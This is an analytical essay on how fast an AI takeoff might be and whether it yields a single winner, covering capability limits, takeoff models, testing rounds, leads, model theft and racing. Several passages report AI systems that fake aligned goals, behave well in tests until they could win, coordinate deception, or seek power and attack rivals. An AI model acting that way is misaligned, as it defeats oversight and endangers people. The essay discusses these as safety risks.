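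On 30 November, two months after OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, still calls it imperative to build smarter AI. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests.

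Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that on the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a takeoff ran through ten successive generations of models, that rule would add twenty weeks.

These proposals would act on the duration of takeoff directly, whereas the 2023 argument relied on changing the start date. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested in 2023 that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. If developers could enforce such a limit, they would have much less reason to start early for the sake of a slow takeoff, because they could slow a late one too. They would still have to coordinate, so Altman's first reason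 for an early start would remain.

His second reason would apply to the limits themselves. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while a limit held frontier models back, so each time the developers raised it, they would have a new overhang to use. Raising the limit often and by small amounts would release the overhang gradually. If they kept the limit in place for three years and then removed it, the gains could come very fast.

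## Does gradual progress leave more time?

Developers who raised a capability limit often and by small amounts would keep progress gradual, but they could still get through all the steps in a year. Matthew Barnett separated gradual progress from slow progress in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). He thought the time AI took to get from AGI to superintelligence mattered less than whether a single project would break the trend and jump far ahead of every earlier one.

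Barnett's example was image generation with GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2014 GANs made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they made faces that looked almost like photographs. Each paper improved only a little on the last and used more compute, but the improvements came quickly. Barnett expected video to go the same way, starting with short, low-resolution clips, and thought it would be unusual if someone produced high-definition GAN video in late 2019.

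He also denied that self-improvement implies a jump. Like Christiano, he expected that before anyone builds a machine that far surpasses people, somebody will have built one almost as good, so the better machine would have only a modest advantage over humans and their existing machines. A modest advantage can compound into a large one, but ordinary economic growth also compounds and isn't considered a jump.

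### Ten doublings without a jump

Suppose that AI capability, by some agreed measure, takes four months to double, and that each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 3.2 months, the third about 2.6, and the tenth 16 days. Together the ten take

4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 17.9 months

By then, capability has grown 1,024-fold, and each step was similar to the one before it. At a constant four months per doubling, the same gain would have taken 40 months.

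Most of the growth comes late. AI becomes about 17 times as capable in the first year, and its capability then multiplies by a further 60 in the next six months. An official who watched the first year carefully and planned for a second like it would badly underestimate the growth, even though progress followed the same trend throughout.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) converts each advance into years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

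The group examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced a large jump. The first nuclear weapons, for instance, increased the energy an explosive releases for its weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. They found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found none that large when AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous, entered an image-recognition contest in 2012, although they had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

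Whether progress counts as gradual can depend on which curve you draw through the past. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped ahead of trend on eleven occasions between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is steady growth. It never jumped ahead by as much as ten years if the trend is a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising. Similarly, the ten doublings are continuous only relative to a trend that already includes the speeding up.

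A threshold of ten years is also a poor fit for a field that moves as fast as AI. If capability has been doubling every four months, a thousandfold gain normally takes 40 months. A developer who made that gain overnight would have jumped ahead by a little over three years, which AI Impacts would not class as even a moderate jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and calls the arguments for one near AGI "uncompelling, but not decisively so". That leaves open whether AI could make a smaller jump that would still matter a great deal for safety.

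### Davidson's model of 2023

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model in which takeoff is short without any jump. The mechanism has held up better than the dates, which are now outdated. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the model's forecast for human-level AI as 2043. The model also includes a "wakeup", when investors realise how much AI matters and start spending on it as governments spend on munitions in wartime. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034, which the post already described as far too late.

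The model ranks every AI system by the "effective compute" used to train it, which is the amount of computation adjusted for better software. The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to do 20 percent of them, and on how fast effective compute grows in the meantime.

Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, with a range from ten to a billion. One argument for a small gap is that humans have about three times as many brain connections as chimpanzees, and tripling the size of an AI model in the usual way takes about ten times as much training compute. If a chimpanzee's brain could never do 20 percent of human work, a factor of ten might be enough to cross the gap. The argument for a large gap is that machines are much better suited to some tasks than to others. People have automated most of the work of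 1700 with methods that are far from automating all of it, and AI might likewise do a fifth of today's work long before it can do the rest.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during the takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 5.7 years at fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. AI speeds up this growth by doing part of the research. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks would do 20 to 40 percent of the tasks in AI research, speeding it up 1.3 to 1.8 times. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

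Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. Assuming progress had no jumps, he put about 15 percent on a takeoff of less than a year and about 60 percent on less than five years. When he also allowed for jumps, his estimate for less than a year was 25 percent. He thought a jump of more than ten years near human level was unlikely, at about 6 percent.

Astral Codex Ten reported that the acceleration was hard to remove in the model's interactive version. It could disappear if adding researchers hardly helps, or if research has to wait on the few tasks AI can't do, such as making chips. Both assumptions seemed inconsistent with experience in ordinary industries, but that experience is weak evidence because no industry has had a hundred million AI workers.

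### When AI improves its own software

Takeoff could be short even though chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if the chip supply stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. It assumes no jumps, only ordinary software improvements that feed back into the research.

Suppose an AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, its software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers, and the pace of progress depends on how many more.

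| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, then 6, then 18 | 2, then 3, then 4.5 |
| Progress explodes | 2, then 3, then 4.5 | 2, then 1.5, then 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed more than doubles each time, progress slows because the workforce doesn't grow fast enough to compensate. If it less than doubles, progress accelerates, and in this example it would become infinite after eight months if nothing else limited it.

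Forethought sums up the race in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. The ten doublings that each took 20 percent less time than the one before correspond to an *r* of about 1.5.

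The evidence comes from fields where people can count the researchers and measure the gains. In image recognition, the research group Epoch estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought raised its own estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements that make AI more capable rather than cheaper to run. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' compute was also growing during the historical gains.

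That range doesn't determine how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 2, all the later doublings before progress neared a physical limit would together take less than two and a half months. If *r* is 0.5, the fourth doubling would take eight months. Progress could still be fast in a fizzle. With an *r* of 0.7, AI software would improve about thirtyfold in a year, roughly the pace that Forethought saw in 2025 from chips, spending and software combined.

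Forethought discusses two bottlenecks, the first of which is compute for experiments. A million AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. But more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Still, past researchers could look for new ideas at each new scale of computing, and AI researchers with fixed chips would run out of new scales.

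The other bottleneck is the months it takes to train each new model. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times more efficient, they could make the next run a third as long and still put ten times as much effective compute into it. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Until runs get shorter, progress would also come in larger jumps, because each new model would include all the improvements made since the last run began.

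Forethought's follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. It assumes that software can improve by six to sixteen years' worth of progress, at the recent rate, before reaching its limits. One of its authors accepted on LessWrong that the real uncertainty about those limits was much wider, which leaves more room for a very large explosion. The experiments used to estimate *r* can't resolve this, because nobody has come close to the limits. Software is also only one of the three feedback loops in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, and chips would probably keep improving.

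### A jump and then a long wait

Progress can slow down or speed up after a jump, so you can't infer the later pace from the jump itself. On AI Impacts' figures, the Eiffel Tower raised the record for the tallest structure in 1889 by about 10,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. The next jump of more than ten years in that record came 42 years later, with the Empire State Building. In 1987, a new material raised the record temperature for superconductors by 140 years' worth of progress, and the record then started rising about fourteen times faster than before.

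An AI takeoff could follow the Eiffel Tower's pattern. Suppose a new training method makes AI 32 times as capable in one week, which is five doublings at once. Each of the next five doublings needs a new generation of chip factories and takes two years. This path reaches the same thousandfold gain as the accelerating one, but takes ten years instead of eighteen months. Someone who had predicted a "fast takeoff" would be right only about the first week.

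### A late and abrupt arrival

Most of these forecasts assume that today's methods, or something close to them, lead to superintelligence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't think large language models will ever run a large project on their own, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. He expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does, "probably" in 5 to 25 years. That AI would go from seeming irrelevant to AGI to being superintelligent within two years.

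Byrnes argues that the brain shows a powerful learning method is possible, and that the method must be fairly simple because its design has to fit in our small genome. Language models get their abilities largely by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how capable they can become. He thinks an AI that learned more like the brain would have to work things out for itself, so it would take a long time to become useful, but once it could reach human level it could go past it with little extra work. He compares it to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from nothing and took much longer to reach the level of a skilled human than to surpass it. He guesses that the last stretch would take at most 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*, and that a single gaming graphics card might be enough for the training.

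The takeoff would be sharp even if AI never improved itself. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) would be so low that nobody would need to increase the effort.

In a long reply under the post, a commenter argues that progress would be smoother. People would build a weaker version of the new method first, probably combine it with language models, and run it on huge clusters before they learned to run it on one card. A method with a simple core can also be slow to develop. The basic recipe for a language model fits in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took years of work. Even in chess and Go, programs took many years to pass through the human range. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero's short but nontrivial step from the level of a skilled human to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

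Byrnes had anticipated part of this. He asks what could hold the new method back for years after it became impressive, and says he can't think of anything. The reply suggests inefficiency, because early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. The disagreement is therefore about whether efficient versions would follow quickly once the method works at all, which no existing system can show. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer went back to Byrnes after being surprised by how capable Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become, and Byrnes still described a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

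### What the testers need

Barnett linked continuity to the strategy of catching dangerous AI systems as they appear and shutting them down. A system might pretend to share its developers' goals while it is weak, then turn on them once they can no longer change it. If one system might suddenly become far more capable than all earlier ones, developers have to get its goals right the first time. If each system is only slightly better than the last, they can monitor it with an AI that is nearly as capable. Barnett thought a failure would then look more like a bad product launch than a takeover.

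Continuity determines whether a lesson learned on one system carries over to the next, but the number of lessons there is time to learn depends on the takeoff's duration. If a round of testing takes three months, including finding and fixing the faults, a one-year takeoff leaves time for four consecutive rounds.

| Path | Length | Full rounds of testing | Growth in capability during a round |
|---|---|---|---|
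| Ten doublings, four months each | 40 months | 13 | 1.7-fold |
| Ten doublings, each 20 percent quicker | 18 months | 5 | 1.7-fold in the first, 4.3-fold in the fifth |
| A 32-fold jump in one week, then five doublings of two years each | 10 years | 40, all after the jump | 1.1-fold |
| Byrnes's new kind of AI | 0 to 2 years | 8 at most | From unimpressive to superhuman over the whole period |

On the accelerating path, the two variables interfere with each other. Capability grows smoothly, but the testers check it only once every three months. By the end of the fifth round, the newest system is already four times as capable as the one they have just tested. By the end of a sixth, the newest system would be 17 times as capable as the one the round started on. At that testing rate, steep growth is effectively a jump, and lessons stop carrying over from one system to the next even though the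 trend is unbroken.

On the path with a jump, testing helps only if the system can't yet do serious harm right after the jump. Testers then have ten years with systems that barely change from one round to the next. Otherwise, forty rounds are no help, because the system is already dangerous when the first one starts. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a variation with the jump near the end, in which AI improves gradually until it is slightly below human level in general ability, then crosses a threshold and takes off. Governments would have warning, but the safety methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on the one that crossed the threshold.

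A smooth rise in ability also doesn't guarantee a smooth change in behaviour. An AI that is biding its time may behave well in every test until it judges that it could win, and monitors trained in the same way might have the same fault. Byrnes adds that a system that keeps learning after its release might later work out something it didn't understand when developers tested it.

Testing can speed up too. If AI shortened each round of testing in step with the doublings, the accelerating path would have room for 13 rounds, as many as the 40-month path, and each round would again cover a 1.7-fold gain. AI could probably write test questions and read transcripts at that pace. But it could not speed up the discovery of faults that appear only after people have used a system for months, or shorten the time a government needs to pass a law, so only a longer takeoff helps with those.

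## Does a fast takeoff produce a single winner?

A longer takeoff gives governments more time to pass laws but also gives the leader's rivals more time to catch up. People therefore often assume that a fast takeoff ends with one winner and a slow one with many. In a fast takeoff, the first developer whose AI can improve itself reaches superintelligence before anyone else can copy the method. Rivals in a slow takeoff catch up or license the leader's AI, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued.

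Takeoff speed alone doesn't determine whether there is a single winner. The argument that a fast takeoff produces one assumes that rivals start well behind. If five developers begin a six-month takeoff within two weeks of each other and progress equally quickly, they will also finish within two weeks of each other. The argument that a slow takeoff produces several contenders assumes that the leader sells copies of its AI and that rivals have enough chips. If one government controlled every advanced chip factory, even a ten-year takeoff could have a single contender throughout.

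Some definitions assume a single winner. The abstract of Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration across the broader economy "or a large firm", so a slow takeoff could also happen inside one company. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a table on a personal wiki, defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, so three rival projects making the same jump in the same week wouldn't count.

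Other work separates the speed of takeoff from the question of whether there is a single winner. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) describes a model with separate outputs for jumps in AI ability, economic growth after human-level AI, and whether there are many comparably powerful systems. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, builds its scenarios by combining fast or gradual progress with centralised or decentralised development.

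### Months and doublings

In 2018 a reader of Christiano's essay suggested replacing "slow or fast" with the questions of how big a lead one team needs for a decisive strategic advantage and how much time we have to solve hard alignment problems. Each can be answered in both clock time and doublings of the world economy.

The reader invented two people to show that one answer doesn't determine the others. Alice expects economic growth to accelerate, the biggest AI projects to benefit from their size, and people to keep control of AI fairly easily. She thinks a small lead would be enough to win. She expects only a few months for alignment work, but the economy will double many times in those months, so she thinks people will have plenty of time measured in doublings. Bob expects little acceleration until one AI crosses a threshold and spirals out of control, many decades from now. He also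 thinks a small lead would be enough, but he expects plenty of time for alignment on both measures.

Bob's takeoff is very short, so his extra time comes from a late arrival date. The question about alignment time therefore still mixes two variables, takeoff duration and arrival date. Someone replied that it was several related questions, because the answer depends on which event we count from and what people have to achieve before the time ends.

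The unit also matters for the size of a lead. If capability doubles every *d* months, a developer who is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival:

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed to be 64 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4-fold | 6 years |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 2 years |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 6 months |

A shorter takeoff therefore helps the leader, provided the lead in months stays the same. Suppose two developers follow the accelerating path of ten doublings in eighteen months, and one starts six months after the other. When the follower starts, the leader is three times as capable. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower is still six months behind and has completed about four, so the leader is roughly 60 times as capable.

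These figures don't show how large an advantage must be to be decisive. A country whose AI does a sixty-fourth as much research as its rival's might still have nuclear weapons, which the rival would have to find a way to counter. The figures also hold only if the six-month gap doesn't shrink, and that depends on where each developer's progress comes from.

### Thirty years ahead of the world

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one AI project the ability to take over the world, whether or not it used that ability. He put the chance at 30 percent or more. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster.

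Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. His example was the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead of everyone else, so none had that advantage over its contemporaries. But if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months might be enough to provide it, and he thought technological leads of that size were reasonably common.

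One reader doubted the German example, arguing that Germany hadn't stockpiled enough fuel and munitions to finish such a conquest and that the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied the rest. Kokotajlo thought that Germany could have seized western Europe before its economy collapsed, or rebuilt its industry in a year or two, but he allowed that the reader might be right. The same reader pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed, but neither was sure what the case implied for AI.

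Another reader objected that the thirty-year figure came from large countries. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double nearly seventeen times to match the whole. The argument mostly has to explain how it could grow that much. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's income and population, and ruled the region three years later. He later added that he imagined a company capturing the US government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

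### Why the lead shrinks

To explain how one project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined projects that discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. The more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. A leader that hoards can use all the public ideas as well as its own, so it can keep pulling away from each rival even if the rest of the world together discovers far more ideas.

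In January 2021, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the world discovers 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If the world then starts discovering ideas ten times faster, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. A decisive lead would shrink from thirty years to three, but it would still take 3,000 ideas, so the leader would have to discover another 2,700 in secret. Kokotajlo compared the difficulty to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

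He used two cars to explain when a lead survives. If identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Projects that share nothing are like these cars, and so are the two developers on the accelerating path. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in seconds.

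A short takeoff that runs mostly on public discoveries might leave the leader only weeks ahead, and a long one could still produce a single winner if most of the research happened in one place. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

One reader of the review thought progress would be more uneven. New lines of research tend to start with easy gains and then get harder, so a developer that opens one up advances quickly and then slows. Developers with different strengths could then lead in different fields. One might have a systematic advantage across many abilities, and another an overwhelming advantage in a single important one.

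### Leaks, copying and sales

Keeping 2,700 ideas secret would be hard. During the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to stop its inventions from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought a single company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

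A reader of the 2019 post added that stolen code is useful only to people who know how to work with it, and that a rival might need more than a few months to learn. Someone else replied that AI would also speed up that learning. Another reader compared AI with battleships. When a new kind of battleship appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it, so a better design gave little lasting advantage. If AI is similar, stolen ideas will help only developers who already have the chips to use them.

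Christiano's main objection was that companies let others use their inventions because the buyers pay, and that a leader that sells nothing falls behind rivals that spend their sales income on further research. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors often support unprofitable projects for years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Another reader thought this would stop working if AI made the whole economy grow very fast, because even Google could not afford the research without earning short-term profits from it.

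The same reader suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo accepted this and proposed that a government could instead tax the booming economy and put the money into one secret project.

Christiano already agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if progress were faster. But he doubted that a company could do it, because having more compute than everybody else combined would require a large share of the world's spending. By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what kind of organisation could win, and both were assuming a gradual takeoff.

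Governments can also change the number of contenders directly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines what would happen if the West's competing projects merged into one. The merged project would have less reason to race, though teams inside it might still race each other, and Chinese developers would remain outside it. The merger would leave fewer contenders without slowing the technology.

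### Attack, defence and lag

Even a leader with far better AI has to use its advantage before anyone can defend against it. Two philosophers modelled this in a draft posted on LessWrong. They imagine two AI systems that each seek power, with the second starting its takeoff some time after the first. An attack permanently disables a system that has no defence ready. The leader's attack succeeds if

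attack time < lag + defence time

If the second system attacks instead, it succeeds only if

lag + attack time < defence time

The duration of the takeoff appears in neither condition because both systems have to complete a takeoff before they can attack or defend, and the model assumes that this takes equally long for both. If the second system could copy the first and complete its takeoff faster, the lag would be shorter.

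The cancellation doesn't mean that speed never matters, because faster AI could also change the three remaining quantities. With invented figures:

| Case | Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Does the leader's attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 days | 10 days | 30 days | No, because 90 is more than 40 |
| Everything is ten times faster | 9 days | 1 day | 3 days | No, because 9 is more than 4 |
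| Attack and defence are ten times faster | 9 days | 1 day | 30 days | Yes, because 9 is less than 31 |

If everything speeds up equally, the result stays the same. The leader benefits when AI makes attacks quicker without shortening the lag, which could happen if both developers kept their research secret. If both relied on public research, the lag would tend to shrink too, for the reason Kokotajlo gave in his review.

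The authors expect the lag between the leader and the next project to be shorter when many projects compete, because more of them will be close to the leader. They expect it to be longer if AI improves in unpredictable jumps, because the next project may wait a long time for its own jump. A jump could therefore produce a single winner even in a takeoff that lasted years. In one of their examples, someone is confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take days. With the probabilities in that example, the leader would win at least 92 percent of the time.

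They take their view of attack and defence mainly from cybersecurity. When both sides look for weaknesses in a system but each has the resources to find only one, the attacker usually succeeds, because the defender has probably found and fixed a different one. A defender that can find nearly all the weaknesses has a much better chance. More research could therefore favour the defender, though they still tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences.

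A system that could win might still decide not to attack. In a fuller version of the model, each system weighs what it would gain by winning against what it would lose if the attack failed, such as trade with the other system. If neither knows which is ahead, both have more reason to defend. A reader added that AI systems might be able to make agreements they could not break, in which case several systems would effectively act as one.

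A decisive strategic advantage also doesn't make a developer the only winner. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 post expected several AI systems to have such an advantage at different times and not use it, because they wouldn't be sure of success. The reader thought two rivals could even have the advantage at the same time, since the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other.

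### Concentration in place of speed

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, prefers to classify takeoffs by how concentrated they are, from those inside a single organisation in a single country to those involving many organisations and countries. His labels leave out speed, but Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, found "concentrated" also ambiguous. He distinguished between who develops the most advanced models, who runs them for customers, and who decides what the AI systems do.

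If two companies developed every leading model and licensed them to a thousand others, which rented them to a billion users, the AI industry would be highly concentrated in development but widely distributed in use. In October 2024 Barnett saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated, and moderately strong evidence that the business of running models was consolidating. He thought control was more widely spread, because many users decided what the systems did. Models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, work against consolidation because any company with enough chips can run them.

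A commenter argued that the three questions are linked, because whoever makes or runs the models can cut off the users, and probably would during a takeoff. Barnett compared this to renting a server from Amazon, which could in principle take the server back but depends on its customers' money and could not use all of its servers itself. Contracts and laws might protect AI users in the same way. He conceded that if a company could seize control of the AI systems it hosted without losing much business, control would have been more concentrated than it looked.

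Barnett's comparison is less reassuring if the takeoff is short. A company that needs its customers' money for another five years has a strong reason to keep serving them, but losing them may matter much less to a company that expects to have superintelligence in three months. A short takeoff could therefore shift control from millions of users to one company, even if the number of developers never changed.

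### Many copies of similar systems

Barnett thought that widely spread control would make the world's AI systems less likely to all act together against people. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had given a reason to doubt this in 2020. He expected AI systems to be very similar even if many organisations owned them.

Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies of an existing model or build on one. Those that trained their own would probably follow a recipe that had already worked, because a failed attempt would be expensive. Once developers used AI to build better AI, each generation would also tend to inherit the faults of the one before. Hubinger thought a takeoff could plausibly be slow and continuous, with many developers, and still produce nearly identical AI systems everywhere. The alignment of the first advanced system would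 then matter about as much as in a sudden takeoff.

He particularly feared that the systems would deceive people and turn on them together. If rival AI systems had different goals, one might rebel before it was ready, because another might otherwise act first or replace it, and this would warn people. Systems with the same goals could wait for the best moment.

A researcher who replied to him agreed that developers would use similar methods but expected them to train their models further on different data for different tasks, which could give the models different goals. The researcher also argued that being similar doesn't guarantee that systems will cooperate, since humans are very similar to each other and still fight. Even identical systems can have conflicting interests if each cares about its own position. And people could still catch an incompetent system trying to deceive them, however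 many copies of it there were.

Hubinger answered that once a system is generally capable, extra training mostly determines which task it does. He didn't expect this training to change whether the system was aligned, though he was fairly unsure. The other researcher thought the answer depended on whether advanced models would develop coherent goals of their own during training. A later post gave two reasons to think models behave more alike as they get larger, but its author was unsure whether this ruled out important differences between them.

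## How much delay can the leader afford?

If most later AI systems descend from the first advanced one, as Hubinger expected, its developer has good reason to check that system carefully before building the next. But rivals keep working during the checks, so the size of the developer's lead limits how long it can delay and still stay in front. How long it actually delays depends on its managers, investors and government.

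A company's slack is its lead over its nearest rival or the delay it is willing to accept, whichever is shorter. A company with a nine-month lead has only two weeks of slack if its board will accept no more than a two-week delay. A company whose board would accept a year's delay has at most a month of slack if its nearest rival is a month behind. The first company could gain slack by persuading its board to accept a longer delay, but the second needs a bigger lead or an agreement with its rival.

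How long a leader can delay depends more on how far behind its nearest rival is than on how many rivals it has. A leader with ten rivals a year behind can wait longer than a leader with one rival a month behind. But having more rivals makes it more likely that one of them is close.

### What six months buys

A developer can use up a six-month lead by stopping for six months, or by working at half speed for twelve months and making six months' worth of progress while its rival makes twelve. Either way, the rival catches up, and the leader reaches every later stage six months later than it otherwise would have. Working at a fraction *f* of full speed for *T* months uses up (1 − *f*)*T* months of lead.

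The same delay changes a short takeoff far more than a long one:

| Takeoff at full speed | With six weeks' delay | With six months' delay | With two years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.4 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 18 months | 19.4 months | 24 months | 42 months |
| 4 years | 4 years and 6 weeks | 4.5 years | 6 years |

A six-month delay triples the length of a three-month takeoff but adds only an eighth to a four-year one. A leader that expects a short takeoff therefore gains much more from the same lead, provided it still has that lead when the takeoff begins. If the leader and its rivals draw on the same public research, a lead measured in months shrinks as research speeds up.

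The table also assumes that the rival moves as fast as the leader. If the rival has fewer chips and works at half the leader's speed, it needs twelve months to make up six months of the leader's progress, so the leader could stop for a year.

### When someone steals the model

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run it. Suppose a leader six months ahead pauses development to test its newest model, and a rival steals the weights in the first week. The rival can then catch up in the few weeks it takes to get the model running, instead of six months. If the leader is still paused, the rival can build on the stolen copy and pull ahead.

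Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says distillation and the evasion of chip export controls have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones. It thinks stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Theft can also reduce how much of its lead a developer loses by slowing down. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough plan for a safety-minded AI company, describes a case where American developers coordinate with each other but guard their models badly, and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaks. If the leader slows down, there is less to steal, so Chinese progress slows too.

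If the leader could finish a takeoff in six months and its rival would need two years without stolen models, the leader could take almost two years without falling behind. It would have to keep moving at about the rival's pace, because a complete stop would let the rival overtake it. The plan depends on knowing that pace, since a leader that underestimates it will discover the mistake only after being overtaken.

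### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would choose if safety slowed them down. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

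Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which gives it almost a 20 percent chance of success. When *e* is 1, it prefers that to letting the leader win, because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. If the leader chooses 0.3, the runner-up can win only by giving up safety altogether, which leaves it no chance of success and so nothing to gain. The leader can therefore choose a safety level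 as high as 0.3, the size of its lead, without giving the runner-up a reason to cut safety to win.

If *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win. The runner-up would need a safety level below 0.3 to win, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With the same lead, the risk of disaster falls from 70 percent to 40 percent because the runner-up minds losing less. In general, the leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by *e*, with a maximum of 1.

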